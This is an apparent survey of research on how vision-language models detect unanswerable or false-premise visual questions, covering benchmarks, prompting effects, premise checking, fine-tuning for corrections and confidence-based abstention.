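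A "None of the above" option is also a clue that the question might have no answer. Miyai and colleagues found that adding it raised the dual accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, from 0.6% to 38.8% on questions whose correct answer had been deleted. The larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B fell from 53.2% to 29.9%, but the new option may not be the cause. The prompt also included an instruction to reply directly with a letter, which preliminary tests had linked to worse results on faulty questions. When the prompt instead included an instruction to choose "None of the above" if every option was wrong, LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored 55.2%.

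He and Chen measured the effect of the hint without using answer options. In direct answering, the model receives only the image and the question. In explicit judgement, they also ask the model whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image alone, and it replies "yes" or "no". On average, eight open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions under explicit judgement, but declined to answer only 11.4% in direct answering. For three closed models, the figures were 94.9% and 16.3%.

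Part of the increase is general caution, because under explicit judgement the open models also rejected 23% of the answerable questions and the closed models 32%. But overall action accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points in both groups, so when asked, the models could often recognise that a question they would otherwise have answered was unanswerable. Explicit judgement is the right test of whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. People who photograph a tin and ask what is in it don't usually add that the question may be unanswerable, so direct answering is a better guide to the replies they will get, unless the app adds that hint.

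## What models do when the evidence is missing

VLMs tend to answer a question unless something in the prompt suggests that it may have no answer. MM-AQA, the benchmark of exam and document questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues released in April 2026, measures this tendency in three 2025 models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-32B-VL.

### Removing the evidence from exams and documents

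The exam questions come from MMMU, a university-level test with diagrams, scans and other pictures. Madhusudhan and colleagues used ten of its subjects, mostly in science and engineering, which gave them 553 questions, 253 of them unanswerable. The other 1,526 questions, 689 of them unanswerable, come from MMLongBench-Doc, a test about long documents such as financial reports and research papers.

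The researchers had 22 ways of making a question unanswerable and chose among them based on where the evidence was. For the exam questions, a language model first judged how much each one depended on its picture. If the picture was essential, they damaged it, for example by covering at least 70% of it with 20 scattered black rectangles. If the picture was mostly decoration, they rewrote the question, because blacking out the picture would not have removed the evidence. For the documents, they hid pages, erased or changed numbers, merged table columns, or changed the year in the question to one the document doesn't cover. For example, they changed the year in a question about Netflix's operating leases from 2015 to 2031.

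Madhusudhan and colleagues then filtered the edited questions. If a VLM answered one with medium or high confidence, they tried a different edit or dropped the question. Two VLMs then judged the remaining questions without seeing the originals. The researchers kept a question if both VLMs called it unanswerable, edited it again if both could justify an answer, and sent it to a person if the VLMs disagreed. Finally, three annotators checked 200 sampled questions from each part and confirmed about 98% of the "unanswerable" labels.

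The models that checked the questions belong to the same family as some of the models later tested, which Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This overlap probably makes the test easier, because the filters removed questions that such models answered confidently. Except where a person had to decide, each unanswerable question is in the benchmark because two VLMs labelled it unanswerable when asked.

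### What a warning changes

The plain prompt told the model to give a direct answer if it clearly could, and didn't mention what to do otherwise. With this prompt, Claude declined 3 of the 253 unanswerable exam questions (1.2%). A second version added a warning that any mistake would have extreme consequences, including prison and a fine for the user, and told the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it was unsure.

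| Model and part of MM-AQA | Unanswerable declined, plain prompt (%) | Unanswerable declined, with warning (%) | Answerable correct, plain prompt (%) | Answerable correct, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| **Documents** | | | | |
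| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 3.6 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 59.8 |

The warning did more than make the models abstain more often. Claude's overall abstention rates imply that, with the warning, it declined only about 5% of the answerable exam questions and 9% of the answerable document questions. It could therefore tell answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but it hardly acted on the difference under the plain prompt. A study by He and Chen found a similar gap between direct answering and explicit judgement.

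Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have signals of uncertainty that they normally suppress. A simpler explanation is that the plain prompt didn't include "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. The second version added both that option and the threats, so comparing the two prompts can't separate their effects. The threats don't seem to be necessary, since Claude declined 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions when it was told only to check what evidence was present and missing before deciding whether to answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning abstention made almost no difference (1.6% for Claude).

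Even with the warning, Claude answered more than half of the unanswerable exam questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues compare the models' best Matthews correlation coefficient, 0.34 averaged over both parts, with 0.83 for human experts. But no person took the test. They derived the human figure by adjusting published MMMU scores for the chosen subjects and assuming 90% accuracy on the documents. They also assumed that experts decline 98.5% of unanswerable questions, which looks generous because they cite a human error rate of about 10.5% on such questions in SQuAD 2.0, a text-only test. Using that error rate instead lowers the human figure only to about 0.77, still well above the models' best score.

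### Which gaps a model notices

Madhusudhan and colleagues break down abstentions by type of edit for one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning. They caution against comparing these rates between the documents and the exam questions, because Claude abstained much more often on the documents overall (about 75%, against 47%).

| Edit | Unanswerable questions | Declined (%) |
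|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | | |
| Question asks for something the picture can't show | 65 | 78.5 |
| Question allows several answers or contradicts itself | 48 | 45.8 |
| Picture blurred, darkened or covered with bars | 60 | 43.3 |
| Picture masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2 |
| **Documents** | | |
| Pages hidden, or figures masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4 |
| Numbers erased or changed, or table columns merged | 196 | 71.4 |
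| Question outside the document's scope, such as a later year | 54 | 64.8 |
| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6 |

Their explanation is that Claude abstains when the gap is obvious, such as when a question is plainly broken or a page is missing, but tries to work out an answer when the evidence is present and damaged. This fits the high abstention rates for broken questions and missing pages.

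The idea that models abstain more when the gap is obvious fits the masked pictures badly. A diagram under 20 black rectangles has an obvious gap, yet masked and cropped pictures had the lowest abstention rate in the table. In the documents, black rectangles over the evidence belong to the category with the highest rate. They reached 85.6% on their own in another run, which also counted Claude's less confident answers as abstentions. The gap is also obvious when a question asks for figures from 2031 in an existing document, but the category that includes such questions had a rate below the average for documents.

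Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the visible parts of a masked picture prompt the model to answer, and that a complete document encourages it to extrapolate. Both explanations are plausible. However, the researchers define an obvious gap as one the model can identify without first trying to recover an answer, which comes close to defining it by the behaviour they want to explain. A fairer test would have people rate how noticeable the gap in each question is before any model is tested on them.

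How easy the answer is to guess may matter just as much. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave several models MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, with all the images removed. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly, or 48%, compared with 76% when it had the images, even though MMMU-Pro was designed to exclude questions that text-only models could solve. Exam questions often contain a lot of information, and the answer options narrow the possibilities further. A question about one figure in a company's accounts gives a model much less information, so it makes sense that masking would produce more abstentions there.

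Guessing can't be the full explanation either, because MM-AQA's masked exam questions supposedly need their pictures. But MM-AQA counts even a guess that matches the original answer key as a failure, so some of the answers behind the 26.2% figure may have been good guesses. Guessing after a warning to answer only when sure would still be a fault, but a smaller one than inventing a measurement.

The 37.6% for contradictory notes is also doubtful, because no evidence is missing from these questions. They test how a model deals with a conflict between sources. In one example, the question is what colour a layer has "according to Fig. 10", with an added note that a later revision of the document shades it grey. The figure is still there in colour, so a careful reader could reasonably give that colour and mention the note, but MM-AQA would mark that as wrong.

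The clearest remaining result is that Claude detected faults in the text far more often than faults in the picture, with 78.5% for broken questions against 26.2% for masked pictures. It may not have needed the picture for many of the broken questions. One rewrite turned a short problem about a sliding ladder into a long one involving a telescopic ladder, an equipment log and a marking in a second image. Wording that odd could be enough to make a model abstain.

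### Questions chosen because models answer them

MM-AQA's filters removed questions that a VLM answered confidently. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead kept only questions that at least three of five strong VLMs tried to answer. Four VLMs wrote these unanswerable questions about photographs and computer-generated images.

The final 12,158 questions are of four types, which Zhu and colleagues illustrate with a picture of elephants near water:

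- Context-dependent questions (3,122) need information from outside the picture, such as why the elephants have gathered there.
- False-premise questions (2,623) contradict the picture, for instance by mentioning a blizzard.
- Subjective or philosophical questions (3,983) ask for opinions, such as whether the scene evokes a sense that all living beings are connected.
- Vague questions (2,430) refer to something like "the thing" without making clear what it is.

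On average, 28 models from 2024 and early 2025 declined 21.3% of these questions. Llama-3.2-90B, an open model from Meta, had the highest rate at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model of similar size from Alibaba, had the lowest at 7.4%. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in rates, excluding OpenAI's models, whose sizes are unknown.

The average is a poor estimate of how often models decline unanswerable questions in general, because Zhu and colleagues picked questions that models tend to answer. The five models used for the filter were also among the 28 tested, and the selection lowers their scores most directly. Subjective questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, lower the average further, since most models declined fewer than 5% of them. It isn't obvious that they should have declined more, because a model can reply that many people would find the scene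 moving without claiming anything false about the picture.

Models declined context-dependent and false-premise questions most often, so they showed some ability to notice a missing cause or a false assumption. But MoHoBench, like VisionTrap, has no answerable questions, so a high refusal rate could also come from a general reluctance to answer. That seems likely for Llama-3.2-90B, which scored lowest of all the models on its reasons for declining and on the helpfulness of its replies.

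Zhu and colleagues also degraded 250 of the pictures and retested five models on the same 1,000 questions about them. Random noise generally made the models decline less often, even though the questions were already unanswerable and the pictures now contained less information. Lowering the contrast had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues suspect that patterns surviving in a noisy picture give the model a false impression that it understands what is there. With false-premise questions, the noise might also hide the evidence that the premise is false. In either case the model should still decline, because it has even less basis for an answer.

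### No picture at all

Models often describe images they were never given, even though a missing image should be the easiest gap to notice. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, in 20 categories ranging from X-rays to number plates. They sent the questions, without images, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models described the non-existent image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray and found nothing abnormal. Asadi and colleagues call these invented images mirages.

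GPT-5 also judged the replies, and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Evaluators often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence. Adding that instruction raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models, apparently because it implies that there is some visual evidence. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than when researchers accessed the models directly, but a line of text stating that one file was attached made the rates similar.

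Asadi and colleagues used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with no image attached. Replies that diagnosed a disease outnumbered those that found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis, and melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses. Telling the model that it has an image makes this a harsh test, but the same thing could happen in practice, because an app might add such a line automatically even if the upload had failed.

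In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on four open models. The benchmark asks questions about two photographs of the same scene, and for this check they removed both. Qwen3-VL-32B still correctly picked which of two objects was closer to a third 63.7% of the time. A refusal can't count as correct, so the model answered at least that share of these questions without the photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-2 replied "yes" to all 300 questions about whether the two photographs were consistent with each other, both when it had the photographs and when it didn't.

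Gemma 4, a 2026 model from Google, behaved differently from the other models. It scored 0% on the consistency questions and 1.7% on the distance questions. Choosing at random between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so it must nearly always have replied with something else. But it also had to count objects, and it gave the right number for 34% of the questions where both photographs showed the same set. It saw no photographs in any of these tasks, which differed only in the form of the question.

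### Gaps in ordinary video

Evidence is usually missing for more ordinary reasons. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short silent videos of household and other everyday tasks. The answer to a question may be out of frame, too small to make out, or something that happened before or after the recording. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 clips. The models include two from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

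ClueProbe also has a category between answerable and unanswerable, called guessable, for questions whose answer isn't shown in the clip but can be narrowed down from clues. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to some finished flooring. The clip ends before the next step, but the finished part suggests what that step will be. The model should give its best guess and make clear that it is guessing.

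Zhang and colleagues first asked the models for a brief answer, without mentioning guessing or declining. They then let the models choose between a direct answer, a hedged guess and a refusal.

| Reply | GPT-6.1 Terra, brief answer (%) | GPT-6.1 Terra, three choices (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, brief answer (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, three choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question, correct answer | 97.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
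| Guessable question, suitable guess | 3.3 | 49.8 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| Unanswerable question, refusal | 47.9 | 78.0 | 39.4 | 86.2 |

The refusal rates for a brief answer are well above those of the 2025 models on MM-AQA, but the questions differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to better models. The eight open models in ClueProbe had refusal rates between 2.9% and 26.5%. Every model refused more unanswerable questions when offered the three choices, and GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash still declined at most 0.5% of the answerable ones.

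Guessable questions were harder to get right. When GPT-6.1 Terra was asked for a brief answer, the clues supported its answer 85.5% of the time, but it almost always stated that answer as fact. When given the three choices, it made a suitable guess, worded as a guess, on about half of these questions and refused to answer another 19.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 34.8%, more than it guessed on. Refusing is safer than stating something false as fact, but it withholds a clue the user might have wanted.

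The footage affects whether a model declines to answer, though not always in the right direction. When Zhang and colleagues removed the video and again asked for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra declined only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions, down from 47.9% with the video, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 15.8%, down from 39.4%. As with the mirages, the models may have treated the question as a description of a scene because they had no footage to contradict it. Some open models declined more often without the video. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, went from 5.0% to 23.3%.

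The models, especially the open ones, were also less likely to decline unanswerable "why" questions than other unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on first-person videos, this time offering the three choices. Qwen3-VL-32B declined 36.0% of the "why" questions and 81.3% of the others, and LLaVA-Video-7B declined 16.0% and 76.6%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-6.1 Terra, at 66.7% and 78.0%, and smaller still for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 80.8% and 83.8%. A model can produce a plausible reason from common sense for almost anything a person does on camera, so it can answer a "why" question without finding the reason in the clip.

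## Checking a question's premises against the image

A system can detect a false premise by checking whether the image contains what the question assumes. If the question is about the colour of a horse, the system can first check that there is a horse. Researchers were building such checks by 2016, with separate components for reading the question and describing the image. A current VLM does both in one network. It can usually detect whether a horse is present when asked directly, but it is much less reliable when the question assumes there is one.

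### Comparing the question with a caption

The VQA systems of 2016 answered every question, whether or not it was relevant to the image. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, separated non-visual questions, which need no image, from false-premise questions, which need an image but don't fit the one supplied. For example, "What is the capital of Argentina?" is non-visual, and a system limited to a fixed set of VQA answers might reply "fire hydrant".

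Most non-visual questions can be recognized by their grammar. "Do dogs fly?" is about dogs in general, whereas "Does this bird fly?" refers to a particular bird. Ray and colleagues trained a small neural network on the sequence of word types in each question (pronoun, verb, determiner and so on) rather than the words themselves, so that it would learn structure instead of topics. Their data had 121,512 questions that people had written about images and 9,952 philosophical and general-knowledge questions from the internet. Averaged over the two classes, the network's accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 75.7% for hand-written rules and 50% for guessing.

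To study false-premise questions, Ray and colleagues paired images with random questions and asked three crowdworkers whether each question applied to its image. In 79% of the 10,793 pairs, it didn't. One method of detecting these pairs used a VQA model's uncertainty, on the theory that a model spreads its probability over many answers when a question doesn't fit. This method reached 64.2% at best. Another used a model to caption the image and a trained network to compare the caption with the question, which reached 74.5%. Replacing the caption with a model-generated question about the image gave 74.6%.

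A caption is a crude substitute for an image because it mentions only the main contents. If the caption is "a man riding a wave", a reasonable question about the man's watch might look out of place. Questions paired with images at random hide this weakness because most are easy to reject.

Ray and colleagues showed crowdworkers two systems' replies to 120 questions, about four-fifths of them irrelevant to the image. One system always answered, and the other first checked whether the question was relevant. The crowdworkers preferred the checking system 65.8% of the time and the other 1.6%. They also preferred it more often on relevant questions, by 22.7% to 4.7%. Both systems used the same VQA model, so their replies to a relevant question differed only when the checking system wrongly declined to answer. Apparently people often minded that less than a wrong answer.

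The checking system replied only that the question didn't seem meaningful for the image. Ray and colleagues suggested that a later system could reply "There is no woman" when someone shows it a picture of a cat and asks what the woman is wearing. To do that, the system would have to identify which premise was false.

### What colour is the cat's tie?

Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, broke questions into separate premises and tested each one. A first-order premise says that an object is present, such as ⟨man⟩. A second-order premise gives an object an attribute, as in ⟨man, tall⟩, and a third-order premise relates two objects, as in ⟨man, holding, racket⟩. For "What colour is the cat's tie?", the method runs roughly as follows:

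1. A parser turns the question into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. Here the objects are a cat and a tie.
2. The system reads the premises off the graph: ⟨cat⟩ and ⟨tie⟩. The question also implies ⟨cat, wearing, tie⟩. The colour is not a premise, because it is what the user wants to know.
3. A small network receives one premise at a time, together with a vector that represents the image, and predicts whether the premise holds. In Mahendru and colleagues' example, the image has neither a cat nor a tie, and the network rejected both premises.
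4. A template turns each rejected premise into a sentence, such as "There is no cat."

To train and test such systems, Mahendru and colleagues built a dataset called QRPE from existing questions and image labels. For each question, they looked for a second image in which exactly one premise was false, and kept the one most similar to the original. For example, a question about the colour of a fork comes with an overhead view of a meal and an orange fork, and with a similar picture of food with chopsticks. Every question occurs once with an image it fits and once with an image it doesn't, so the wording alone can't reveal the label. QRPE has 53,911 sets, each with a question and its two images. In a manual check of 1,000 sets, the premise was false for the second image in 97.3%.

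The best detector compared the question, its premises and a generated caption, and reached 75.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Adding the premises as a separate input raised accuracy from 74.4%, although they came from the question itself. The simpler network that tests individual premises reached only 61.1%. A system built from these parts would therefore often detect a problem with a question but misidentify it.

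The pipeline can fail at the first step because the parser was designed for captions, and a question, unlike a caption, may mention something without asserting it. For example, "Is the little girl moving?" doesn't imply that she is. Similarly, the parser can extract "many giraffes" from "How many giraffes are in the image?" when the right answer may be zero. Mahendru and colleagues dropped questions about existence and number from QRPE for this reason, but a system in use would still receive them.

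The best detector was 76.7% accurate when an object was missing but only 56.0% accurate when an attribute was wrong. Only 3,876 of the 53,911 examples were about attributes. *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (Prabhakar, Kulkarni and Zhang, 2018) relaxed the rules for building QRPE and produced about 3.7 million image-question pairs. Its networks scored up to 89% on the paper's own questions about missing objects but only about 66% on QRPE, so they probably learned some patterns specific to how the new pairs were made.

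On attributes, their best network scored 79%, but 87% of their attribute pairs were relevant, so a system that called every question relevant would have done better if the test data had the same mix. Some of the labels are also hard to defend. "What is in the small container?" counts as having a false premise when it is paired with another picture whose labels call the container large, and Prabhakar and colleagues concede that a viewer may not be able to tell whether the container is small or large.

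Neither dataset tests relations. Mahendru and colleagues tried to include them, but it is hard to verify automatically that a relation is false, since a man who is holding a racket may also be swinging it. If a system is asked about the color of the cat's tie, and the photograph shows a cat next to a man in a red tie, ⟨cat⟩ and ⟨tie⟩ both pass because both objects are present. The system then reports that the cat's tie is red without checking whether the cat is wearing it.

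Other premises are unstated, so a parser can't extract them. The question about the tie assumes that it could refer to only one cat, and that the picture records colour, which a black-and-white photograph doesn't. A question can also repeat a false impression that the image creates, such as the exaggerated gap on a chart with a truncated axis, so a quick look seems to confirm the premise.

### A false detail inside a longer question

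In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether current VLMs can reject one part of a question and answer the rest. Their benchmark, KoNA, released in September 2026, covers five reasons not to simply comply, including false premises, details that the image hides, and unsafe requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote half of the questions. Crowdworkers checked the test set, which has 1,500 images, 300 for each reason.

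Each image comes with three questions. For a picture of a yellow sign that shows a large cat followed by two small ones, they are:

- **Single:** whether the sign shows a large cat followed by three small cats.
- **Compound:** whether the three small cats following the large cat appear to be wearing collars.
- **Fully answerable:** the compound question with "three" corrected to "two".

The false details are deliberately slight. The instructions for writing them called for changing one character or digit in visible text, or changing a count by one.

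| Model | False detail, single (%) | False detail, compound (%) | Hidden detail, single (%) | Hidden detail, compound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63 | 14 | 58 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 38 | 47 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| InternVL3-2B | 40 | 10 | 27 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35 | 9 | 32 | 27 |

GPT-5 corrected the false detail in 63% of the single questions but only 14% of the compound ones. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of separating the faulty part of a question from the valid part. However, only the compound question has a false premise, because it presupposes the number of small cats, while the single question asks about it. The questions about hidden details better test the effect of adding a part, because the compound version only asks for two things, such as the type of a games controller and the text printed on it. On those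 questions, GPT-5's score fell by 10 points instead of 49.

The drop on false premises still helps distinguish failing to see a detail from failing to check it. On at least 49% of the images, GPT-5 rejected the false detail when asked about it directly but failed the compound question about the same image. Mistakes in the valid part probably explain few of these failures, since GPT-5's answers to valid parts were factually correct 91% of the time across KoNA. For example, GPT-5 could see that there were two cats but didn't count them when asked about collars.

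Telling the models to correct false premises helped some of them, but such an instruction is of little use if a model doesn't look for errors. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 40% to 57% on the compound false-premise questions and from 50% to 87% on those about hidden details. GPT-5 rose from 48% to 66% on hidden details but only from 14% to 18% on the false-premise questions.

Newer models have the same weakness. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with eight questions about each of 1,800 pictured subjects, four with true premises and four with false ones. The false premises changed an attribute, swapped the subject for a related one that isn't in the picture, altered a spatial relation or invented an action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.6% of the true-premise questions right and 30.6% of the false-premise ones. The older GPT-5.2 did worse on true-premise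 questions (67.9%) but was better at objecting to false premises (40.4%). Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.6% on true-premise questions and 49.3% on false-premise ones.

Nearly all the models did worst on questions that also required knowledge from outside the image. GPT-5.6 Sol handled only 11.9% of the false premises in these questions correctly. The model must recognise the subject and know enough about it to see what is wrong with the question, so examining the image more closely may not help. Li and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes applied a fact about the real subject to the invented one.

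Li and colleagues scored most true-premise answers by matching them against the expected text and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the free-form replies to false premises. Its judgments matched human ones on 94.3% of 300 replies, all from one model. Differences in scoring could explain a few points of the 43-point gap in accuracy, but hardly all of it. The paper also reports the relative drop from true-premise to false-premise accuracy as a measure of proneness to hallucination, which can mislead. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scores better on this measure than Gemini 3 Flash despite doing worse on both kinds of question, because its true-premise accuracy was lower to begin with.

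### Reasoning about an object that isn't there

Many models can reason in writing before they answer, which should give them a chance to check a question's premise. *PVFH-Bench* tests whether this helps, using absent objects that resemble something in the picture. For each of 258 photographs, a VLM chose a visible object, such as a newspaper, and a similar object that isn't there, such as a magazine. Five models answered four kinds of question about each photograph, with and without reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy.

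| Question | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? (present) | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the magazine in the image? (absent, but similar to the newspaper) | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? (absent, resembles nothing in particular) | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? (absent, but similar to the newspaper) | 60.9 | 40.2 |

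Reasoning helped slightly on questions about whether the magazine existed and did the most harm on questions that assumed it did. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on questions with this assumption involved an object that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. Raising the amount of reasoning from minimal to high in two ByteDance models did not steadily improve their results.

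The written steps suggest how this happens. When asked about the magazine, Qwen3.5-Plus described the paper on a man's lap as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then worked out where it was without settling whether it was a magazine. In another case, the question was whether the licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. The model concluded that there was no licence plate, added "But I have to answer the question", considered which other signs the user might mean, and replied that the plate was on the right. It seems to have treated the left-or-right wording as an instruction to choose a side.

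Reasoning can also help. When Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to KoNA's compound false-premise questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 40% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 38% to 49%, while GPT-5 stayed at 14%. Whether reasoning helps may depend on the false detail. A model that looks again at a sign with two small cats can see that "three" is wrong, but a model that looks again at a newspaper finds more features that a magazine would share. Reasoning probably helps if it leads the model to recheck the premise, and hurts if the model uses it to look for something that could fit.

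### Training a model to correct

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate 1,200 model replies: 1,000 to compound questions, 100 to single ones and 100 to fully answerable ones. The second stage applied group relative policy optimisation to 80 compound and 20 fully answerable questions. In this method, the model writes four replies to each question, a judge gives each a reward, and training makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely.

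For a compound question, the reward R is:

- R = 1 − 0.3 · F, if the reply handles the faulty part correctly;
- R = 0, if it doesn't.

F is 1 if the answer to the valid part is factually wrong and 0 otherwise. For the question about the collars, "They aren't wearing collars, and there are only two small cats" scores 1. "They are all wearing collars, but there are only two" scores 0.7 despite getting the collars wrong, while "They aren't wearing collars" scores 0. Ranking the second reply above the third would be odd as a measure of usefulness, since the user asked about collars. It makes more sense as a way to train the models to point out false premises, because they lacked that habit but could already answer most valid parts.

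| Model | False detail, single (%) | False detail, compound (%) | Fully answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, before | 40 | 10 | 77 |
| InternVL3-2B, after | 86 | 82 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before | 35 | 9 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after | 86 | 72 | 71 |

The training worked, but it lowered scores on fully answerable questions, by seven points for InternVL3-2B and two for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The size of the drop depended heavily on the training data. When Kim and colleagues left fully answerable examples out of the first stage and skipped the second, InternVL3-2B's score on such questions fell to 38%, because it had learned to object to almost any question. Including those examples raised the score to 60%, and adding the second stage raised it to 70%.

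GPT-5-mini judged all these replies. It agreed with people on 94.8% of 640 decisions, and on 93.8% of those about how a reply handled a whole compound question. GPT-5-mini also assigned the rewards during training, so the tuned models may have learned to write replies that it scores highly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same training replies, it gave exactly the same reward in 85.2% of cases. Small differences are therefore less trustworthy, but the choice of judge can't account for a rise from 10% to 82%.

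It is less clear how far the habit carries over to other questions. The tuned models were trained on questions that came from the same prompts as the test questions, and GPT-5 was not, so their lead over it is weak evidence of general ability. On compound versions of MM-UPD's mismatched images and questions, InternVL3-2B improved from 16% to 60%, but Kim and colleagues had added the answerable parts with their own procedure. Their best evidence is the model's improvement from 32% to 72% on 250 VizWiz questions in the users' own words, each with an answerable and an unanswerable part. These questions probably test abstention more than correction, since few VizWiz questions seem to have false premises.

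### Correcting, declining and answering the rest

A model should correct a premise only if the image shows that it is false. It shouldn't deny that there is a horse, for example, when one may be behind a closed stable door. The right reply also depends on how much of the question can be answered without the premise. If the cat isn't wearing a tie, there is no colour to report. But the model shouldn't simply refuse the question about collars, because the image shows whether the small cats wear them, regardless of how many cats there are.

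Whether every false detail deserves a correction is debatable. Someone who miscounts the cats on a sign and asks about their collars may not care about the number, and a reply that corrects every slip would be tiresome. But a wrong digit in a bus route number could send the user to the wrong place. KoNA counts a failure in both cases if the model doesn't mention the error, so a low score doesn't measure how often users would have been harmed. A sensible rule would be to correct a detail whenever the user might act on it, and otherwise to mention the error briefly if the correction is certain.

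The correction itself can be wrong. One KoNA question describes a man's T-shirt as reading "SHIW". A tuned model correctly rejected this but said the shirt read "SHUW", when it reads "SHOW". Rejecting a premise takes less evidence than correcting it, so a model that can see that the third letter isn't an I, but can't make out what it is, should say only that. Another tuned model said too little when asked about a spice jar's shape and brand. It correctly said that the brand was illegible but never described the shape.

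Sometimes the most helpful reply answers a slightly different question. If a user asks where the magazine is and the picture shows a newspaper, "There's no magazine, but there is a newspaper in the lower half" corrects the premise and probably gives the user what they wanted. Automatic judges can score such replies differently. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite often rejected the object in the question and then gave a position anyway, either for a visible substitute or for a hypothetical version of the missing object. On the hardest questions in *PVFH-Bench*, it scored 68.6% with the original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, but 54.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, which was stricter about these mixed replies. A reply that gives the newspaper's position deserves credit as long as it makes clear that the object is a newspaper, but a reply that gives a position for the nonexistent magazine contradicts its own correction.

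## Deciding to abstain from the model's confidence

A premise check catches only the faults that its designers anticipated. Selective prediction looks at the answer instead, and withholds it if it is probably wrong, whatever the reason. The procedure works with any model whose answers come with a confidence score:

1. The model answers a held-out set of questions whose right answers are known, and each of its answers gets a score.
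2. The operator decides what error rate is acceptable, say 10%.
3. The operator finds the lowest threshold at which the answers that reach it have an error rate of at most 10%.
4. In use, the system gives an answer if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The held-out questions need to resemble the ones users will ask. If users' photographs are blurrier, more than 10% of the answers may be wrong.

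### A selector for visual questions

Whitehead and colleagues brought this procedure to VQA in 2022. The simplest score they tried was the probability the model gave its top answer. VQA models of that time chose from a fixed list of answers, so synonyms could split the probability and make the model look unsure. Whitehead's team compared this score with a recalibrated version and with a Selector, a small neural network that predicts an answer's accuracy. The Selector receives the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. They trained it on about 86,000 questions from VQA v2 and tested it on 106,000 others.

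The table shows how many questions CLIP-ViL, their most accurate model at 70%, could answer at each level of risk.

| Score | Coverage at 1% risk (%) | At 5% risk (%) | At 10% risk (%) | At 20% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer's probability | 6.83 | 34.08 | 54.00 | 82.30 |
| Recalibrated probability | 12.43 | 36.02 | 54.03 | 82.54 |
| Selector | 15.66 | 37.92 | 55.81 | 82.74 |
| Perfect selection | 65.71 | 71.86 | 77.79 | 87.51 |

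At 1% risk, the Selector more than doubled coverage but still fell far short of perfect selection. At 20% risk, the choice of score hardly mattered. The Selector also needed information about both the image and the question. Versions given only one of them answered at most 0.02% of the questions at 1% risk.

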